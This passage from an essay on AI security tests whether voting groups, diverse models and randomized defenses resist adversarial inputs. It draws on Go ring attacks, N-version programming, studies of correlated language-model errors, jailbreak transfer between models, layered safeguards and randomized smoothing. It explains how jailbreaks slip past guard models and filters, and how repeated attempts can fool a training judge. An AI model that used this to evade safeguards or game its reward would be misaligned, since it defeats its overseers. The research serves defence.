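KataGo has improved since then. According to the *Extra Networks* page on the project's website, training to fix blind spots continued through 2025. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But Wu still called the underlying problem unsolved. Rings come in many sizes and can combine with other fights on the board in a huge number of ways, so some combinations will still defeat the network. An adversary usually settles on one combination that works and stops exploring,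 so the attacks found so far are a poor guide to how many remain.

KataGo also moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. An announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary play, and ring attacks beat the 2024 transformer program even though it also played at a professional level.

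### How closely Go resembles amplification

Go should favor the defender in several ways. The attacker can only make legal moves, the rules determine who has won, and KataGo trained entirely by playing against an opponent. An overseer judging a transit plan has none of these advantages. The problem also extends beyond games. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can both consistently get around the safeguards of frontier AI systems.

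Other differences make Go a harsh test of Christiano's idea. He asked for a starting agent that was already fairly secure, but KataGo's network without search lost every game to the ring adversary. His starting point was a person, and even novices can learn to defend against rings once someone explains them. A group of people, or of good imitations of people, might also notice a strange situation and treat it with suspicion, while KataGo's search applies the same procedure to every position. Wu built that search to find good moves, not to amplify security.

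KataGo's training also gave it little chance to repair the flaw. Rings were rare when KataGo played itself, so each cycle of search and training mostly improved its handling of other positions. Iterated amplification could have the same problem if its training questions rarely resemble the ones an attacker would choose. But developers could include unusual questions, and Christiano's plan calls for further training on unusual inputs.

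A Go adversary also makes many moves and sees the reply to each one. Someone attacking a group that answers questions might have only one message. That limit would make an outsider's task harder but would not hold back a model in training, which gets as many attempts as its developers will pay for.

KataGo's search most closely resembles a group of copies in that it consults the same network at every step, as the copies all consult the same model. The adversary trained only against KataGo won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman Go programs with separately trained networks. People have since used the ring attack to beat both programs.

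## Replacing copies with different models

The adversary that beat KataGo in nearly every game won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. This suggests a reply to the independence objection. If developers build the group from different models, an input that makes one member fail may not work on the others.

When the models differ, an attacker who has to beat a majority needs an input on which most of them fail at once. Suppose three models vote, and each always fails on its own set of inputs, which makes up 1% of all inputs, and never fails on any others. The group fails only on inputs that belong to at least two of the sets, so its security depends on how the sets overlap.

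| Overlap of the three bad sets | Inputs that beat the majority | Random guesses needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No number is enough |
| As much as chance would produce | 0.03% | About 3,400 |
| A tenth of each set is common to all three, the rest separate | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Complete | 1% | 100 |

A majority vote among three different models stops every attack if no input breaks more than one of them, because the other two outvote the broken one. If exactly the same inputs break all three, the vote stops no attacks and the models are no safer than three copies.

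Disjoint sets are hard to achieve when the inputs are open-ended text. Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose three models each have a different trigger phrase. Very few random texts contain one of the phrases, and far fewer contain two, so the models would almost never fail together in tests on random text. But an attacker who knows two of the phrases can put both in one message and win the vote. Finding the second phrase only adds to the attacker's work, whereas Christiano wanted to multiply it. Different models protect a group much better if attacks on them are hard to combine, for example because the text that fools one model makes another more likely to detect the attack.

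### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee analysed N-version programming, in which programs written by separate teams vote on each answer. The approach dates from 1978, and its main obstacle used to be cost. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

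Early analyses of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs to avoid filtering the same fault out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

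The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. But the faults often looked unrelated. They explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults in different parts of two programs could still make both fail on the same input. Two AI models could likewise have different flaws and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

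Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and one of the critics Knight and Leveson were answering, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They replied that he had no data to show this. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA had also repeated the analysis on 20 other programs, whose developers used a process much like the one Avizienis favored. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote those programs, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

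Both experiments nevertheless showed a large benefit from voting. The first two columns of figures below come from Knight and Leveson's reply. The last column, calculated from the formula for a three-way vote, gives the highest rate possible if failures were independent.

| Failures per 100,000 inputs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's 27 programs | 70 | 4 | At most 0.15 |
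| NASA's 20 programs | 600 | 20 | At most 11 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs voting together failed more than 25 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but about 17 times less often than one program. In NASA's experiment, voting made failure 30 times rarer. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think it unfair to treat these results as a case against diversity. They add that Airbus flight-control systems, which run different programs side by side, have been used very extensively with apparently no critical failure in the parts that use diversity. They also say there is very little evidence about how large the benefit of diversity is, even on average, and that estimating it for any particular system remains very difficult.

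A small change to the earlier formula for copies, p² + Var(θ), shows what different models can add. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the failure rates of models A and B on input x. If their random choices are separate, both fail on x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over the inputs of ordinary use gives:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. For two copies, θ_A and θ_B are the same function, so the covariance becomes the variance, which cannot be negative.

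Suppose model A fails on 2% of attempts at legal questions and never on medical ones, model B does the reverse, and users ask equal numbers of each. Each model fails 1% of the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one question in 10,000, but they never fail together. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, explain that developers can aim for this result by "forcing" diversity, or requiring teams to use different methods in the hope that the teams will find different inputs difficult.

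The covariance and both experiments describe ordinary use. An attacker wants the input x that maximizes θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and that product can be close to 1 on a rare input even if the covariance is zero or negative.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the researchers compared 349 models. When both models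 in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance.

When three models vote on a multiple-choice question, a wrong answer can win a majority only through this kind of agreement, because at least two models must choose it.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. In these data, the goal of choosing accurate models therefore conflicts with the goal of choosing different ones. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

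Shared mistakes also weaken groups in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

How surprising this agreement is depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using a baseline in which some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more likely to be chosen. The excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

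But this baseline has to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models appeared unrelated because the analysis treated the questions they all missed as simply hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

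The choice of baseline matters more for explaining why models make the same errors than for judging whether a vote works. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, the vote fails, however hard the question was. The explanation helps a developer choose a new member. The new model will probably also fail on questions that are hard for every model, but it may avoid errors that come from the existing members' shared origins. In the larger collection of models, Jo and colleagues found clusters that seemed to follow who had built the models, and concluded that shared difficulty did not explain all of the agreement.

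Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to use only models' output text to identify which ones fail differently. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To measure how many patterns two models' responses shared, they used a compression program, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together, and removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared. They then measured how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

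Pairs of models whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared fewer failures. The average rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared failure was −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-corrected measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Differences in meaning alone had no clear relationship with shared failure, so two models that express different ideas may still make the same mistakes.

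The correlation is modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing members this way makes a group more reliable. Like the other two studies, theirs measured ordinary errors on test questions not designed to break the models.

### Training the same model again

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how well jailbreaks for one model work on others that are more or less closely related to it, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

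Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage involves random choices, which a number called the seed determines. Chang and colleagues took models pretrained on 25 different collections of text, or data recipes, with three seeds for each. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models.

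Twins are two models from the same pretraining run that differ only in the post-training seed, which changes the order of the training examples. A same-recipe pair has the same pretraining data and safety training but comes from two separate pretraining runs. A cross-recipe pair also differs in its pretraining data. None of these pairs are copies in the sense of the independence objection, because even twins have slightly different weights.

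The researchers ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections, and an automated judge decided which responses were refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, which is an estimate of θ(x) with failure defined as not refusing. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' vulnerabilities across all the prompts and corrected it for the noise from using only 20 responses per prompt. Two true copies would have a correlation of exactly 1.

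| Pair | Correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one model also reliably breaks the other | How often one model's worst tenth of prompts breaks the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Same recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Different recipes | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A prompt counts as reliably breaking a model if the model refuses it at most one time in ten. Even true copies would score below 100% on this measure, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each refusal rate.

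Repeating the safety training therefore changes very little, while repeating the pretraining changes more. Using new data as well as a new pretraining run adds only slightly to the difference. The choice of data affected how often models broke more than it affected which prompts broke them.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from the original and repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to that of same-recipe pairs than to that of twins. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out calculations are enough to make two runs produce different models. Twins therefore share one particular trained model, which repeating the same instructions does not reproduce.

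The models do differ, as the paper's title stresses. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on its twin 67% of the time, but on a same-recipe partner only 27% of the time. For a group that votes, the similarities matter more. Suppose three models come from separate pretraining runs on one recipe, and a prompt reliably breaks the first, meaning that the model fails at least nine times in ten. Such a prompt also reliably breaks each of the others in 60.9% of cases, so it reliably breaks at least one of them in at least 60.9% of cases. In those cases, at least two of the three models fail reliably, and the majority fails at least about 81% of the time.

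That calculation uses prompts that weren't written for these models. An attacker who knew which models were in the group could keep only the prompts that beat a majority of them, or search for new ones that do.

The results come from small models, with at most a billion parameters. Stronger models may refuse most known jailbreaks, and the overlap among the jailbreaks that still work could be larger or smaller. The automated judge also missed many refusals, which made the models look more vulnerable than they were. But when two of the researchers labeled responses from four of the models by hand, twins still overlapped more than same-recipe pairs.

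A new round of safety training takes relatively little computing but produces a near-copy. A new pretraining run produces a more distinct model, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a high-end AI chip. Developers using iterated amplification would face this choice in every round. They could distill the group into several new models instead of one, but if those models all started from the same pretrained model, they would probably be very similar. All the new models would also learn from the same group's answers, including any mistakes.

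### Seven safeguards around one model

A developer can instead protect one model with several kinds of defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. One was a guard model, a separate language model that judges whether prompts and responses are harmful. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, and two were filters that look for unusual text. The sixth was a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The seventh makes several versions of a prompt by altering some of its characters, runs the model on each version and takes a vote.

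The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training. For each safeguard, an automated search tried to get the model to carry out 100 harmful requests, writing new prompts designed to get past that safeguard. For each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated φ, the correlation between the two lists of successes and failures. φ is 1 if the search succeeded against both safeguards on exactly the same requests, and 0 if success against one gives no information about success against the other.

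Some requests are easier to get through than others, so even two attacks on an unprotected model tend to succeed on the same ones. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times with no safeguard. The average φ between these runs was 0.620, which they used as the baseline.

Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline by at most 0.026, less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates used for the baseline. The six pairs with the guard model had much lower values, from 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because the guard stopped nearly every attack, which left too few successes to compare.

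So no pair of safeguards failed together detectably more than two attacks on an unprotected model succeed together. That does not make the safeguards independent, because independence would put φ near zero. If two safeguards face the same inputs and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two safeguards lets through half of all attacks and their failures are independent, 25% of attacks will get past both. If their failures are correlated with φ = 0.62, about 40% will.

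Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to share weaknesses because they all surround the same model. They found that the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards, and the rest was too small to attribute to how the safeguards work. They could not rule out their original explanation, because testing it would require changing the protected model while keeping the safeguards the same.

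The 21 correlations also compare failures by request, while the independence objection concerns a single input that defeats every copy. Two safeguards might both fail on a request even though each would have caught the prompt that beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from their searches. Four of the seven, the two filters and the two probes, each made no difference to the model's response on at least 770 of the prompts, and two of those four made no difference on any. These four therefore failed together on most of the prompts, despite their different designs. The guard model, by contrast, blocked 786.

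They also attacked the safeguards in combination, with each one able to veto a request.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single safeguard other than the guard model | 65% |
| Six together, without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

Six different safeguards used together did somewhat better than the best of them alone. But more attacks beat all six than the 47% a developer would have predicted from the results of attacking each safeguard separately. All seven safeguards together did about as well as the guard model alone, and the full set refused 83% of the harmless requests in a matching test.

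Even the guard model's success depended on the attacker. In a second set of attacks, a language model read the protected model's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first search and got past the guard model 19% of the time. A different attacker can therefore change both how diverse a set of safeguards is and how strong its best member is. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, too few attacks succeeded to show whether any pair exceeded the baseline.

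### A million predictors

Christiano once considered using far more than three or seven models. In their 2018 exchange about amplification, Yudkowsky recalled Christiano's scheme for getting trustworthy imitations of people out of AI systems that might be hostile. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would aim only to predict faithfully. Wherever the predictions differed enough, the developers would check what a real person did and discard the predictors that were wrong.

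This scheme needs only one honest predictor, not a majority. Even if all the others are hostile, its disagreement with them prompts a check. An error would go unnoticed only if every predictor shared it.

Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors would take a million times as much computation, while competitors built AI without that handicap. He thought a slowdown of about 20 to 1 was closer to what a project could tolerate. He also tentatively estimated that exposing each bad predictor could take 14 million samples of human behavior, each covering a day of one person's thinking.

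Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough. But he agreed that the extra computation was a problem, and he was stricter about it than Yudkowsky, calling even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". He had listed the large ensemble as one possible approach, and had hoped to reduce the computation with an implicit ensemble, which would represent many predictors without running each one separately. By the time of the exchange, he had become quite pessimistic about that too, partly because he suspected that even a million predictors would not be enough. He had become more optimistic about verifying how models behave and making their reasoning transparent.

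## Making the copies behave randomly

Separately trained models are expensive and still tend to fail on the same inputs. Another reply to the independence objection is to add randomness, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the group will do. Developers can randomize a copy's answers, the choice of which model answers, or the input each copy reads. Of these, only randomizing the input comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even when every voter is a copy of the same model.

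### Random answers

Deterministic copies all give the same answer to a request, so a vote among them doesn't change the result. Suppose instead that each copy picks at random from ten ways of working through a request, and that an attack succeeds against three of them. The failure rate θ(x) is then 30%, whereas a copy that always used one of the three vulnerable methods would fail every time. Because 30% is below one half, a majority vote can lower the failure rate further.

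If the attack works against seven of the ten methods, a vote makes failure more likely. Randomness can also create new risks. An attack that works against only one method never beats a deterministic copy that uses another, but it beats a random copy 10% of the time. The same randomness helps a copy that would otherwise always use the vulnerable method, because its failure rate falls from 100% to 10%.

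The randomness also has to affect the step that goes wrong. Language models already choose their words partly at random, but if an argument for sabotage persuades a model however it words its reply, θ stays at 1. Christiano hoped only that random behavior would make it hard for an attacker to steer the copies into one exact, unusual phrase.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails against a random system can send the same input again. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, it fails with probability 1 − θ, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. So:

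P(at least one of k attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

If an input works with probability θ = 0.01 on each attempt, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. Voting changes how many attempts the attacker needs.

| One copy fails | Attempts for a 95% chance, one copy | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
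|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 10,000 | about 7 billion |
| 30% | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Lowering θ from 100% to 30% is therefore not enough if attackers can keep trying, unless the group has far more than eleven copies. The acceptable failure rate, τ, has to shrink as the number of attempts grows. If attackers can make a million attempts and users will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, τ can be at most about one in a hundred million.

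In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this problem the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. It matters most where attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and where one success is worth a lot. Attacks on a public chatbot can meet those conditions, and so can attacks on a judge that rewards a model in training, since a trick that works 1% of the time will sometimes earn a reward.

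Detection can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, who then loses access. Each attempt succeeds with probability θ, fails and exposes the attacker with probability (1 − θ)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore θ / (θ + (1 − θ)d). For θ = 0.01, this is 1% if every failure exposes the attacker, about 9% if one failure in ten does, and about 50% if one in a hundred does.

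Some decisions happen only once, such as the example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* of a final check on a finished model, which the model cannot defeat by trial and error. But if developers respond to a failed check by changing the training settings and running the check again, the next model gets another attempt. Even a single check is hard to rely on if the model knows enough about it to prepare.

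A developer could also make the group reuse the same random choices whenever it sees the same input. Resending a message would then achieve nothing. But the attacker could change a few words, which might have the same effect as a fresh attempt.

### Drawing one model at random

A group with several different models can pick one at random to answer each request, instead of having them all vote. The attacker may know every model and how likely the group is to pick it, but does not know which one will read the next message. The attacker's best success rate on a single attempt is then:

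the maximum, over all inputs x, of the total weight of the models that fail on x

A model's weight is the probability that the group picks it. For three deterministic models with equal weights, an attacker's chance of success depends on how many of them a single input can beat.

| Most models that one input can beat | Best attack on a random draw | Best attack on a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 0% |
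| Two | 67% | 100% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

If no input beats more than one model, voting is clearly better, because it blocks every attack, while an attacker facing the random draw has a 96% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. If some input beats two models, the vote always fails against it, while the random draw resists one attempt in three. Giving each model a veto would stop that attack. The random draw also uses less compute, because it runs one model per request instead of three.

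If the copies are identical and deterministic, a bad input makes all of them fail. The failing copies then have a total weight of 1, so choosing a copy at random does not reduce the chance of failure.

### When a random mixture is more secure

Most of the theory about random mixtures concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The attacker can change each picture, but only by too little for a person to notice. A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of pictures it gets wrong when the attacker makes the best allowed change to each one. For a random mixture, adversarial risk is the average probability of error under the same conditions.

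Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that some mixture of two classifiers beats any single deterministic classifier. They build the mixture by finding the best attack on the first classifier, then adding a second classifier that is the best possible response to that attack. Efficient attacks on one then don't work on the other. The proof covers problems with two categories and an attacker who is penalized for changing pictures.

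They also built such mixtures from neural networks and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under attack, their mixture classified 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. This looked like a large gain from very little extra computing.

The apparent security gain came from a weak test, in which the attack tried to increase the average error of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that for simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an imaginary classifier somewhere between the real ones. The attack can therefore miss a change that would fool one of the real classifiers. They wrote a new attack that works on the members one at a time and keeps each adjustment that doesn't make the mixture more accurate. In their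 reconstruction of the defense, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the old attack to 40.7% under the new one. The single network scored 45.7%, so adding the second network had made the system less secure.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks deliberately trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks designed for one of the others. A random draw among the three scored 43.4% under the old attack but only 14.9% under the new one. If no change could fool more than one network, the draw would have scored about 67% on pictures that all three normally get right. So a single change could usually fool two or three networks at once, even though attacks designed for one rarely worked on another. Similarly, the adversary that beat KataGo but usually lost to Leela Zero is weak evidence that the two have separate weaknesses, because nobody had trained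 it to beat both.

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be their adversarial risks. Let D be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but cannot fool both with the same change. A random mixture beats both classifiers if and only if:

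D > |r₁ − r₂|

The best mixture then gives them equal weights, and its risk is (r₁ + r₂ − D)/2. If the risks are 40% and 50% and D is 20%, the mixture's risk is 35%, lower than either classifier's alone. If D were 5%, the developer should use the first classifier every time. The neural-network mixtures from 2020 failed this test because an attacker could fool the second network on essentially every picture, which made the difference in risk too large.

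The benefit of mixing is also limited. If m classifiers each have a risk of r, no random mixture of them can have a risk below r/m. Measured gains fall far short of that limit. On CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks specifically to work well as a mixture, and accuracy under attack rose from 48.7% for one network to 52.1% for the mixture. If all four had been as robust as the first and shared no weaknesses, accuracy could have reached at most about 87%.

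Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the analysis to any number of classifiers. For each picture, they compare the total weight of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time with the largest weight that a single change can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. They proved that:

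risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

For identical copies, the gap is zero, so mixing them gains nothing. At the other extreme, the paper describes an infinite family of classifiers in which an attacker can fool any one member every time, but no single change fools two of them. A mixture spread evenly over the whole family has a risk of zero.

They also proved that with two categories, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust. If a random classifier labels requests harmful or harmless, a developer can pick any threshold and build a deterministic version that answers "harmful" whenever the random classifier's probability of saying so exceeds that threshold. The average adversarial risk of these versions over all thresholds is no higher than the random classifier's, so at least one version must be as robust as the random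 classifier. If the random classifier is a mixture of several models, each deterministic version is a weighted vote among those models.

For a safety check with a yes-or-no answer, a well-chosen voting rule can therefore replace the random draw, although it may have to run every model. This does not carry over to problems with more than two categories. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed such problems in which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They also identified three conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. A group that writes open-ended answers has far more than two possible outputs, so randomness may help there, but these results don't show how much.

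### One model voting on noisy inputs

Adding random noise to the inputs can help even when every voter is the same deterministic model. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture and adds different noise to each. The model classifies every noisy copy, and the most common answer becomes the final output. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, sets its strength.

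Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy version of the original picture, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every change smaller than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two points are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1 could alter one pixel as much as possible, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps on a scale of 255.

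The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy versions around it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the versions the model could receive after the attack were also likely before it. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two categories, the model that loses the most votes from a given shift is one that divides all pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this model, the probability of the right answer falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where s is the size of the shift and Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹.

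| Size of the attacker's change | Highest possible failure rate of one voter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% |

These figures use the same σ and p_A as before. At the certified radius, a voter's failure rate could reach one half, the rate at which a majority vote stops helping.

The theorem depends only on these probabilities, so it still holds if the attacker has the weights and unlimited time to search. The voters share every weakness, but none receives the attacker's exact picture. Much larger random changes mask the carefully chosen change that would fool the model on its own. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest these probabilities can guarantee, because for any larger change, some model with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

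In practice, nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The program estimates it from many noisy samples, so each certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Size of change covered | Right answer, certified | Right answer with no attack |
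|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

In smoothing, most of the protection comes from showing the voters different inputs, and the noise doesn't have to be unpredictable. Lucas and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise patterns for every prediction. When they optimized attacks against each version, the two were about equally robust once five or more noisy copies voted. When they submitted the same picture repeatedly, the version with fresh noise did worse, even with a hundred copies voting. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows theoretically that, with enough noise patterns chosen at random in advance, the fixed classifier will very probably perform about as well as the random one.

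Holding the randomness fixed can still weaken a defense. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defense that adds noise to a picture and then uses a second model to clean it. It classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns.

### Smoothing for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel. A word is either there or not, and randomly changing one can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that chat systems wrap each message in a fixed template, which the noise must not alter.

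SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. One of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested works in much the same way. Robey reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) that one extra run of the model can make it up to 20 times more robust, though it modestly reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

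SmoothLLM has a weaker kind of mathematical guarantee than the one for pictures. The guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two kinds of jailbreak, one that uses the model's gradients to search for a prompt and another that rewrites requests in natural language. Success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack has at most a small probability ε of succeeding after k changes, and estimates the resulting protection from data.

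This is more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on how attacks behave. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change below a certain size, including changes nobody has thought of. An estimate of ε from known jailbreaks is weak evidence about a new one that an attacker designs to survive typing errors. A persuasive argument in plain English may survive them easily, since language models can read misspelled text.

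Removing words at random can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Suppose an attacker changes 5 words in a 200-word message, and each voter sees a different random selection of 20 words. About 59% of voters will see none of the changed words. If all of those voters answer correctly, the attacker cannot win the vote, whichever five words they chose. Voters who see no changed words remain a majority as long as the attacker changes no more than six. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* proposes a certified defense based on random removal. But the voters must still understand the message, and 20 scattered words out of 200 are rarely enough to judge an argument.

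*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis that developers can apply to any smoothing defense for language models. It also presents a defense that needs no access to the model's weights and reports that this defense works against adaptive attacks. The mixtures of 2020 also did well against an attack that their designers considered adaptive, so other researchers will need to try to break the new defense.

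All these certificates protect the system's answer to an original, harmless input, and only against changes that stay close to that input. An attacker who writes the whole message doesn't have to stay close to anything. If 99% of the noisy versions of an argument for sabotage persuade the model, smoothing will certify the wrong answer. The noise leaves most of the argument in place, because removing it would also remove what the voters need to answer. Some mathematical functions avoid this conflict, because a program can hide the chosen input completely and still recover the right answer.

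## A case where copies of one faulty program can be made secure

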